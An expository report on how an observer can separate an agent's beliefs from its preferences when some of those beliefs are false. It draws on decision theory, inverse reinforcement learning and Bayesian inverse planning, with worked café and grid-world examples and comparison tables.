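# Separating an Agent's Beliefs from Its Preferences When Some of Its Beliefs Are False

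## Beliefs, preferences and the two stages of inference

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Its choices depend on what it wants and what it believes, so a choice based on a false belief can mislead an observer about what the agent wants. For example, a patient who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it causes the disease may care about her health as much as a patient who accepts it. An observer who sees only the refusal and assumes she has her facts right will conclude that she cares less.

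A belief here is whatever the agent takes to be true about the state of the world, the effects of its actions, or what it has been shown. Researchers usually write a belief as a probability. Economists need to separate beliefs from preferences because they forecast how people would respond to an untried tax or price, and judge whether it would leave those people better off. Machine-learning researchers need to separate the two because they build programs that learn goals from human choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they independently arrived at closely similar mathematics.

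### Acts and outcomes

A person can prefer one outcome to another (staying dry to getting wet) or one act to another (taking an umbrella to leaving it at home). Both are called preferences, but only a preference between acts always involves a belief.

The statistician Leonard Savage built this distinction into a theory of choice in 1954, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lays out with the umbrella as its example. States are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as rain. Outcomes are the things that matter to it. An act attaches an outcome to each state: a stroll without an umbrella is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains, while a stroll with one is comfortable either way. Beliefs concern states, desires concern outcomes, and the value of an act f combines the two:

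U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

The sum is over the states s. P(s) is the probability the agent assigns to s, and the utility function u scores the outcome the act produces in that state.

Two walkers with the same preferences over outcomes can act differently because their beliefs differ. Suppose both score the very comfortable stroll 10, the comfortable one 7 and the wet one 0. The first gives rain a 10% chance, so she values going without the umbrella at 9 and going with it at 7, and leaves it behind. The second gives rain a 50% chance, so she values going without it at 5 and going with it at 7, and takes it.

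Preferences over outcomes can still depend on a belief when someone describes the outcome loosely. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, discuss a chess player who keeps choosing lines of play that capture the opponent's queen. The player wants to capture the queen only because she believes it leads to a win. To remove belief from the description entirely, one has to describe the outcome in terms of something the agent wants for its own sake.

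### Reward, return and noisy choice

The umbrella problem ends after one choice. For longer stretches of behaviour both economists and machine-learning researchers use the Markov decision process, a model in which the agent is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The rules of that movement are the dynamics, written p(s′|s,a). A reward function r(s,a) gives a number for how much the agent values taking action a in state s; it plays the part that utility plays in decision theory. The return is the total reward over a course of action, usually with later rewards counting for less:

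return = r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

An agent that plans well picks the policy with the highest expected return. But it has to work out that expectation from the dynamics it believes in, its internal dynamics, and these may not be the true ones. Much of economics closes the gap by assumption. Under what economists call rational expectations, Rawat and Rust explain, the agent's subjective probabilities equal the actual ones, so the analyst can estimate the dynamics from data and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Sometimes the analyst can fix the other unknown instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could safely take the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and who then worked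 back to what the servers believed about where to aim. (They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.)

Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, so most models add noise. The commonest is Boltzmann choice, also called softmax or logit, in which the probability of an option c grows with the exponential of its expected value:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how the parameter β affects an agent's choices. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best option. With two options, the probability of choosing each one depends, for a given β, only on the difference in their expected values. At β = 1, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2.

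This noise has been interpreted in two ways. In the economic models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the agent always takes its best option, and its behaviour looks random only because it responds to passing considerations that the observer cannot see. An early Bayesian method in machine learning treated the same randomness as error. Neither interpretation accounts for a false belief, which pushes choices in the same direction every time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that an analyst who treats systematic departures from optimal choice as noise will infer the wrong preferences. Their example, which concerns temptation rather than ignorance, is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

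### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the problem is to find a policy that earns a high return. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. One can train a program to copy the expert's turns, or one can work out what the expert was trading off and use that to plan new routes.

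Recovering the reward takes more work than copying a policy, but it is useful when circumstances change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it was learned in, while a reward function can in principle carry over to new ones. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" trained by imitation failed completely when two of its legs were disabled. An ant trained on a recovered reward function learned a new way to crawl. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 model of travellers' route preferences on Google Maps, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million trips and which improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

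Every such method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, because nobody observes the preferences themselves. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that the usual assumption is noisy optimality, and that how much an error in this assumption matters depends on what the inferred reward function is for. A wrong reward function that yields good behaviour is enough for copying a skill, but not for finding out what someone wants.

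Noisy optimality also assumes that agents know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and considers a viewer who is still finding out which films she enjoys while a recommendation system tries to learn the same thing from her choices. Her early choices reflect guesses about what she enjoys, and these guesses are also beliefs that can be wrong.

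Learning from comparisons requires less of the person, who judges which of two recorded stretches of behaviour, called trajectories, is better instead of demonstrating a task. The standard model, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, is again Boltzmann choice. Each trajectory has a score, and the chance that the judge picks the first is exp(score₁) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂)). In 2017, Christiano and colleagues popularised the machine learning version, in which the score is the reward collected within the trajectory. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model where the learning program, rather than the judge, has a faulty picture of the world.

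A judge's false belief misleads a learner by changing how the judge scores behavior. In a grid-world example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers the clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that has a correct model of the grid, and treats her as having the same model, can assign a large reward to the left edge.

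### Describing the agent, then correcting it

It takes two stages to work out from an agent's choices what it would want if it had true beliefs. The first, descriptive stage is to infer what the agent believes and wants now. Evans and colleagues formulate this stage as Bayesian inference. They consider every combination of beliefs, utilities and other traits the agent might have, and calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each. They then weight each result by how plausible the combination was beforehand, which gives a probability for every combination. An accurate description includes the agent's mistakes, such as a belief that a closed shop is open.

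The corrective stage asks a counterfactual question: what would this agent prefer if better beliefs replaced the false ones and its reward function stayed as it was? The answer is its corrected preference. It calls for something that the descriptive stage does not, namely an independent source of truth about the world, since the agent's own choices show at most what the agent thinks. (Learning the truth may also change what someone wants. The preference that results from both changes is the ideal preference, a separate and harder matter.)

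An early version of this division comes from economics. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes to elicit a person's beliefs through bets, compare those beliefs with the objective probabilities, and only then build a theory that connects preferences to behaviour. In its example, a person who has just watched a fair coin land heads six times asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails she asks for the reverse. Her bets show that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, that is, she thinks the other side of the coin is "due". Since she attaches blueberries to the result she thinks likelier each time, she must like blueberries more. Once her belief and preference have been described this way, the belief can be corrected to the true probability of one half. She should then have no preference between the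 acts, because both bets offer an even chance of either berry, but her preference between the outcomes stays the same.

The assumption of rational expectations helps explain why people often treat the two stages as one. If the analyst assumes that the agent's beliefs are already true, there are no false beliefs to replace, and the corrected preference equals the observed one by construction. The corrective stage then seems to be absent, but the analyst has assumed its result.

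### The two cafés

The same action can support different conclusions about an agent's preferences, depending on what the agent believed. In an example adapted from Evans and colleagues, an agent takes a roundabout route past a Noodle Shop that is closed. The agent may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If it did know, the walk is no evidence about whether it wanted noodles, and the observer has to look for another explanation, such as that it wanted to avoid being tempted by a donut store on the shorter route.

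Reduce this to one repeated choice. Café B is certainly open, and a visit is worth 1 to the agent. Café A is worth u if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and the agent believes that it is open with probability p. The expected value of heading for A is therefore p·u + (1 − p)·0 = pu, against 1 for B. With Boltzmann choice and unit noise, the agent heads for A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(pu − 1)))

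Suppose an observer watches an agent for a long time and finds that it heads for A on 73% of occasions. That requires pu − 1 = 1, so pu = 2. The agent could be certain that A is open and value it at 2, give it a 50% chance of being open and value it at 4, or give it a 25% chance and value it at 8. All three agents would behave identically, so the observer could not tell them apart by watching more instances of the same choice.

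Now suppose A is actually open a quarter of the time. Correcting the belief means replacing p with 0.25 and leaving u unchanged.

| Believed chance that A is open (p) | Worth of A if open (u) | Share choosing A now | Expected worth of A at the true 0.25 | Share choosing A after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 73% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 73% | 2 | 73% |

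These agents would also need different advice. Given the truth, the agent with u = 2 does better at B, the agent with u = 4 has no reason to favour either café, and the agent with u = 8 should keep heading for A. Other pairs of p and u are also possible. An agent who gives A only a 10% chance of being open must value it at 20 to behave this way, and correcting its pessimism would raise its share for A to 98%. Since p cannot exceed 1, u must be at least 2, so the corrected share cannot fall below 38%, but it can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

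Assuming rational expectations would let an observer infer the agent's preferences from its choices, but the inference can be wrong if the agent's beliefs are false. An observer who knows that A is open a quarter of the time, and assumes that the agent knows it too, solves 0.25u = 2, gets u = 8 and predicts that learning the truth would not change the agent's choices. If the agent was actually certain that A was open, its true u is 2 and the right prediction was 38%, even though u = 8 fits the observed choices perfectly under the observer's assumption.

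It is therefore best to start with identification, which asks whether unlimited data of a given kind would fix a quantity uniquely. In the café, such data fix the product pu but not p or u separately, and more general results show limits on what choices of any kind can reveal. The next step is to model the agent's beliefs and its update process, the rule by which it changes them when it gets new information, such as a "closed" sign on A's door. If several explanations still fit, the observer needs a probe, which is a question or a change of circumstances for which they predict different choices. It is safe to correct the beliefs and compute what the agent would prefer only after these steps. The last step is to check the result against fresh behaviour. If the agent learns A's real opening record, believes it, and still heads there 73% of the time with its tastes unchanged, then an analyst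 who had settled on u = 2 was wrong.

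## What choices can and cannot identify

An observer can often tell, before collecting any data, whether beliefs and preferences are separable. The observer looks for a change in the beliefs and a compensating change in the preferences that together leave every possible choice the same. If such a pair of changes exists, the observer can never distinguish the original agent from the altered one by collecting more choices of the same kind. In the café example, halving the believed chance that A was open and doubling A's worth left every choice the same.

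### When utility depends on the state

Savage's formula allows the same trade once the worth of an outcome can depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Write u(s,x) for the utility of outcome x in state s, so that an act f is worth Σ p(s)·u(s,f(s)). Take any other probabilities q(s), as long as p and q are both above zero in every state, and replace u(s,x) by p(s)u(s,x)/q(s). The q(s) cancels:

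Σ q(s) · [p(s)·u(s,f(s)) / q(s)] = Σ p(s)·u(s,f(s))

Every act keeps its value, so the agent ranks all acts as before.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within the year. She can pay $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent about buying it. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must give him a 90% chance of recovery, because she stands to lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means that she gives him a 50% chance.

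Suppose the true chance is 50% and a doctor convinces her of it. If she had believed it was 90%, she was too hopeful and should now be keen to buy. If she had believed it was 50%, she was right and stays indifferent. Her original choice is consistent with either belief, but what she prefers after the correction depends on which one she held.

Savage ruled out the trade by assuming that utility is the same in every state. Then p(s)u(x)/q(s) is an admissible utility function only if p(s)/q(s) is the same for every s, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, q must equal p. His axioms only partly support this assumption. They require that a person who prefers one prize to another has that preference in every state, and that her choice of which of two events to bet on does not depend on the size of the prizes. An agent who satisfies all the axioms behaves as if she had a state-independent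 utility function, but her actual utility function may be different.

The objection goes back to Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Its central case is a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. If it would make him more cautious with money, or make him prefer having less of it, his bets violate one of Savage's axioms, which alerts the analyst to a problem. But if he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and each dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died, his bets satisfy every axiom and the analyst concludes that he gives her a two-thirds chance. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the analyst concludes that he is certain she will live.

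Tsakas reports that Savage admitted the difficulty was serious but was willing to put up with it until someone found a better approach. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), objects that state-independent utility is a convention that the axioms do not imply and that no choice could confirm or refute.

Drèze's answer was to study people who can influence which state occurs. For example, a homeowner who can guard against fire will take more care under some insurance contracts than under others, so the probabilities depend on the contract. The rescaling now has to work for all the contracts at once, but the ratio p(s)/q(s) will usually differ between them. Baccelli proves that no rescaling works if the person can bring about as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the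 state is equally burdensome however she does it, and that her utility does not depend on the act itself. If she can bring about fewer independent sets, identification is only partial, according to Drèze's later survey with Aldo Rustichini, *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (2004).

Other work, such as Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), derives both probability and utility without restricting how a person's preferences in one state relate to those in another. But as Baccelli explains, this work needs preferences that no one can observe as choices, such as what a person would pick if the probabilities were ones the analyst stipulates.

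Tsakas also uses real bets but changes what they are about. Suppose the paralysed husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Whether or not he recovers, she does not care which he took. Her beliefs about which he took can therefore be inferred, separately from her feelings about his recovery, from bets on "drug or placebo" that pay only if he recovers and others that pay only if he doesn't. Suppose these bets imply that she would put the chance he had the drug at 60% if he recovered and 40% if he did not. Since she knows the overall chance he got the drug is 50%, she must also put his overall chance of recovery at 50%. By Bayes' rule, she then gives him a 40% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is the chance she would have given him without the trial. The method fails if the drug has side effects she minds, or if she thinks it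 does nothing.

### Any reward fits any policy

All of this assumes that the agent combines beliefs and utilities correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner D, which turns the reward into a policy π, so D(R) = π. The planner includes the agent's false beliefs, along with forgetfulness, impatience and every other failing. The observer knows π completely, including what the agent would do in states it has not yet reached, and wants to recover R.

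Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let D be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Nothing in the behaviour can then count against any R. Three of the pairs that always fit are especially simple:

- A reward of zero everywhere, with the planner that always returns π. This agent wants nothing and acts from habit.
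- A reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward. This agent hates whatever it does and unfailingly picks it.

Even if a planner D and a reward R correctly describe a person, the pair (−D, −R) fits that person's policy π equally well. Here −D is the planner that treats any reward as D would treat its negative, so (−D)(−R) = D(R) = π. Someone who pursues R fairly well therefore makes the same choices as someone who wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

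An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the return the person would get from the best policy minus the return they get from the assistant's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R, helps show why. Suppose that under R the best policy returns 10, the worst returns −10 and the assistant's returns 4, so its regret is 6. If the person actually wants −R, the best return is still 10 but the assistant's is −4, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, here 20, which is the largest regret possible under either reward function. At least one of the two regrets must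 therefore be at least half of it.

The usual escape from such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the thing in question. Any pair that fits can produce π in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs in the list consist of π plus a few lines of code, which puts them close to the minimum. A realistic account of a person ought to be longer, because it has to say how strong each bias is. (In one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers swayed what they would pay for goods, and apparently more so for chocolate than for wine.)

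That last step is a conjecture, which they support by argument. The complexities also depend on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. But whether or not the conjecture holds, the mirror image is about as simple as the true pair in any language that can express negation briefly. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot settle even whether the person wants R or its opposite.

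### If the only fault is a false belief

This report is about an agent who does what she thinks best but is wrong about some facts. That assumption rules out planners that ignore their reward and agents that always pick what they hate. How much else it rules out depends on which false beliefs the observer will consider.

Assuming that the agent is rational excludes very little if the agent may believe anything about what its actions do. Suppose the reward depends only on the states the agent reaches, and is higher in state g than in state b. Suppose also that the agent believes, wherever it is, that the action a policy π prescribes leads to g and every other action leads to b. Following π is then the best it can do given its beliefs. This works for any policy and any reward that isn't flat, so the theorem still holds with a perfectly rational planner. If g and b are swapped in the agent's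 beliefs, the same policy fits the opposite reward.

The problem also arises with more plausible beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because he is playing confidently, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites for this decision. Suppose Alice sees before deciding that Bob's hand is actually weaker. She still calls if she wants money, but folds if she wants to flatter him.

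Limits on belief narrow the possible explanations of a choice. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the café agent had to value A at 2 or more. More generally, an observer can reject any reward under which some other option would have been better in every state the agent thinks possible, since no belief about the state could then justify the choice. When the agent knows exactly what each option will bring, its choice shows which outcome it prefers. A belief that explains one choice must also fit the next, unless the agent has learned something in between. But a change in p(s) can still be offset by a change in u(s,x), even if the agent is flawless and the observer knows all its preferences between acts.

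### What restores identification, and at what price

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour. The observer can choose among several such assumptions, each of which can be wrong.

An observer who knows an agent's beliefs and knows that it plans well can infer its reward function by watching it in varied environments. Behaviour cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward function or whether the function has been multiplied by a positive number, because neither changes which behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing the optimal policy under every possible dynamics removes the remaining ambiguity. In practice, this takes a great many environments, and the agent has to know about each change. Someone who hasn't heard that a shop has new opening hours will walk the old route, and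 an observer who assumes she has heard will misread her preferences. If the planner is unknown, varying the environment doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward could produce the same behaviour by following a preset response for each environment.

An observer who knows the rewards can instead learn about the planner. When the goal is obvious, as it was with the professional tennis players, any systematic error must come from the planner, and the observer can apply what she learns to tasks where the goal is unknown. This works only if the agent thinks the same way in both kinds of task. People often don't. For example, a driver may judge distances well but house prices badly.

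One can also assume that the agent is close to rational. This rules out the mirror image, since nobody who is nearly rational reliably achieves the opposite of what they want. The assumption is poor when a false belief leads someone far from what is good for them, which is when correction matters most.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) described an early experiment that tested the assumptions of known rewards and near-rationality. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the six kinds of demonstrator, one planned optimally, three were short-sighted or inconsistent about the future, and two had false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident kind overestimated the chance that a move would have its most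 likely result and so took risky shortcuts, while the underconfident kind underestimated that chance and made wide detours. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

A neural network served as the planner. One method trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. The other used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward.

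| Method | Average score over the twelve demonstrators |
| --- | --- |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start near optimal, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from an arbitrary start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but using a network lowered scores by about as much as learning raised them. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98%, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 87%.

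The results for false beliefs are harder to interpret. When the overconfident and underconfident demonstrators had no noise, assuming they were optimal scored about 88%, roughly as well as learning did. This is only weak evidence that false beliefs are harmless, because an inferred reward scores well if it picks out the best square on the grid, and a demonstrator who misjudges the risks on the way usually ends up there anyway.

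For the bottom row, Shah and colleagues did nothing to keep the planner close to rational. The resulting model predicted behaviour better than any of the others but was almost useless for inferring what the demonstrators wanted. On new grids with the same rewards but the walls moved, it predicted 73% of the overconfident demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the method that started near optimal. Yet it scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with any of them. So even accurate prediction in new surroundings doesn't show that a method has separated beliefs from preferences.

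### Recovering beliefs from known goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer the model from a policy and known goals.

Their method gives the agent either-or goals. To find the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, they tell the agent that it can succeed in two ways. It can open with move 1 and then reach s′ at most k times in 100 tries of a in s, or it can open with move 2 and then reach s′ more than k times in 100 tries. A competent agent opens with whichever move gives it the better chance. If it opens with move 2 for every k up to 29 and with move 1 from 30 onwards, it is acting as though the probability were about 30%.

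Richens and colleagues prove that this works for any agent that is good enough at such goals. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one with a failure rate of one half. If an agent pursues only goals about the very next step, its policy provably reveals nothing about the dynamics. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agent mastered longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them.

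The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds. An agent with badly false beliefs would fail at many of its goals, so the guarantee would not cover it. But Richens and colleagues point out that one can instead assume only that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same questions, with the same error bound, then recover the dynamics the agent believes in. Comparing those with the true dynamics would show which of its beliefs are false. The observer has to be sure that the agent has adopted the goals she sets, which is easier with a program than with a person, and that it acts consistently on its beliefs.

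*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that randomise. A randomising agent's model can still be recovered if its failure rate is below one half, but the estimate is coarser.

The table compares these kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data in each case.

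| Evidence | What it can fix | What the observer must assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All preferences between acts | The product p(s)·u(s,x), up to a change of scale and zero point | The agent maximises expected utility |
| The same, with state-independent utility | Both p and u, with u up to scale and zero point | An outcome is worth the same in every state, which choices cannot confirm |
| Choices by someone who can influence the state | Both, if she can bring about enough different probabilities | Influence costs the same however she uses it, and utility does not depend on the act |
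| Bets on a related event | Beliefs about the original event | She has no stake in the related event once the original one is settled, and thinks the two are connected |
| A complete policy, with the planner unknown | Nothing about the reward | Nothing |
| A complete policy, where false belief is the only fault | Which rewards no admissible belief could explain | Limits on what the agent might believe |
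| Optimal policies under all possible dynamics | The reward, up to an added constant and a positive multiple | The agent knows the dynamics each time and plans perfectly |
| Behaviour in some tasks with known rewards | The planner's errors, and from them an estimate of rewards in other tasks | The agent plans in the same way in both |
| Behaviour of a nearly rational agent | Whether it wants R or −R, and roughly how much it values each outcome | Its false beliefs do not lead it far astray |
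| Behaviour under many known multi-step goals | The dynamics the agent believes in | It adopts the goals and acts consistently on its beliefs |

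## Inferring beliefs and preferences together from observed actions

An observer cannot infer an agent's beliefs and preferences from its choices alone, and so has to make assumptions about how the two produce behaviour. The standard method is joint Bayesian inverse planning. The observer models how an agent with given beliefs and a given reward function would plan, then works backwards from the observed actions to the combinations of beliefs and rewards that could have produced them. Most researchers who use the method call the reward function the agent's utility or desires.

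### The calculation

In the earlier example of the two cafés, B is always open and worth 1. A is worth u if it is open, and the agent believes it is open with probability p. The observer considers only two possible beliefs (p = 0.25 or 1) and two possible utilities (u = 2 or 8), and initially gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. The observer then sees the agent head for A on 11 days out of 15.

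The observer calculates how often each candidate agent would head for A under Boltzmann choice. If that share is f, the probability of the record is f¹¹(1 − f)⁴. The observer then multiplies this by the agent's starting probability of 25% and rescales the four results to add up to 100%, which gives the last column.

| Belief that A is open (p) | Worth of A if open (u) | Predicted share for A | Probability of the record, relative to the best candidate | Probability of the candidate after 15 days |
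| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2 | 38% | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 73% | 1 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 1 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 8 | 99.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last column is the joint posterior. After 15 days of watching, the observer can nearly rule out two of the four candidates, and what they infer about the utility now depends on the belief. If they later learn that the agent thinks A is always open, u is almost certainly 2. The separate posteriors don't show this. Adding up the rows gives a 49.5% chance that p is 1 and a 49.5% chance that u is 8, so an observer who looked only at those figures would wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing.

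An observer could distinguish u = 2 from u = 8 by watching the agent choose after it learns something new, but not by watching more of the same choices. If the agent can see that A is open before it decides, p is 1 whatever it believed before. An agent with u = 2 would then choose A 73% of the time, and one with u = 8 would choose it 99.9% of the time, so a single visit to B would be about 300 times as likely if u is 2 as if u is 8. To make this inference, the observer has to know what the agent saw and how it changes its beliefs in response.

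### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues apply this method to agents that may be tempted as well as misinformed. Five things define an agent:

- its prior belief p(s) about the state of the world;
- its utility function U;
- its type Y, which is either free of discounting, Naive or Sophisticated;
- its discount rate k;
- its noise parameter, the β of Boltzmann choice.

For an agent that knows the state and does not discount, the expected utility of action a in state s is

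EU(s,a) = U(s,a) + E[EU(s′,a′)]

The expectation is over the next state s′ and the agent's next action a′. The formula is recursive, because what an action is worth now depends on what the agent expects to do afterwards. An agent that discounts divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd:

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′,a′,d + 1)]

Under this rule, called hyperbolic discounting, an agent's preference between two rewards can change as they get closer. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, which it values at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which it values at $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, it takes the $100. A Sophisticated agent foresees this switch and plans around it, while a Naive agent expects to stick to its plan.

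To allow for false beliefs, Evans and colleagues also average the expected utility over the states the agent thinks possible. When the agent observes o, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, p(s|o) ∝ p(s)p(o|s), so it can start with a false belief about a shop and correct it when it reaches the door.

The agents walk around a small grid with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting at close range. The shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe passes a donut branch. A Naive agent who prefers the cafe takes this route and ends up eating donuts. A Sophisticated agent with the same preference takes a longer route past the Noodle Shop.

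If the Noodle Shop is closed, the agent may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In the joint posterior, a firm belief that the shop is open is correlated with a strong preference for noodles, because an agent with that belief is most likely to take this walk if it also values noodles highly. The observer therefore cannot summarise what the walk reveals about the agent's preference for noodles in a single number, because that depends on what the agent believed about the shop.

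Under this method, an agent's most probable preference can also be for the option it chooses less often. In one test, the agent ate at the Donut Store in two episodes and at the Vegetarian Cafe in one. The posterior probability that it preferred the cafe was 0.59, and this rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choice. The two donut visits fit an agent that prefers the cafe but gives in when it passes the donuts, and the long detour in the other episode fits an attempt to avoid them.

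Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew all the facts, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it preferred the Vegetarian Cafe. People then rated four explanations of a new trip. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation when the agent ended up with donuts, and to avoiding temptation when it took the long way round.
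- They gave 71 other people no such background and asked them to explain one of the two trips in their own words. The three commonest kinds of explanation were the three that the model scored highest. Both people and model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.
- They showed 50 people the three episodes, and 54% inferred a preference for the Vegetarian Cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is also possible.

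These agents were invented, so they had no true preferences to check anyone's answers against. The experiments show that the method's explanations of behaviour are similar to people's. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### How people attribute beliefs and desires

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested in more detail whether people make such joint inferences. In their task, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. There are two parking spots and three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) that might be in them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food.

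People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although that truck never appeared. Walking takes effort, so he must have hoped for something better than Korean food, and he then turned down the Lebanese food.

Sixteen people watched 73 scenarios of this kind. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues used correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare the average ratings with the predictions of their joint model, two versions of it with a part removed, and a rule that used only the direction the student moved.

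| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desire | Correlation with their ratings of belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full joint model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

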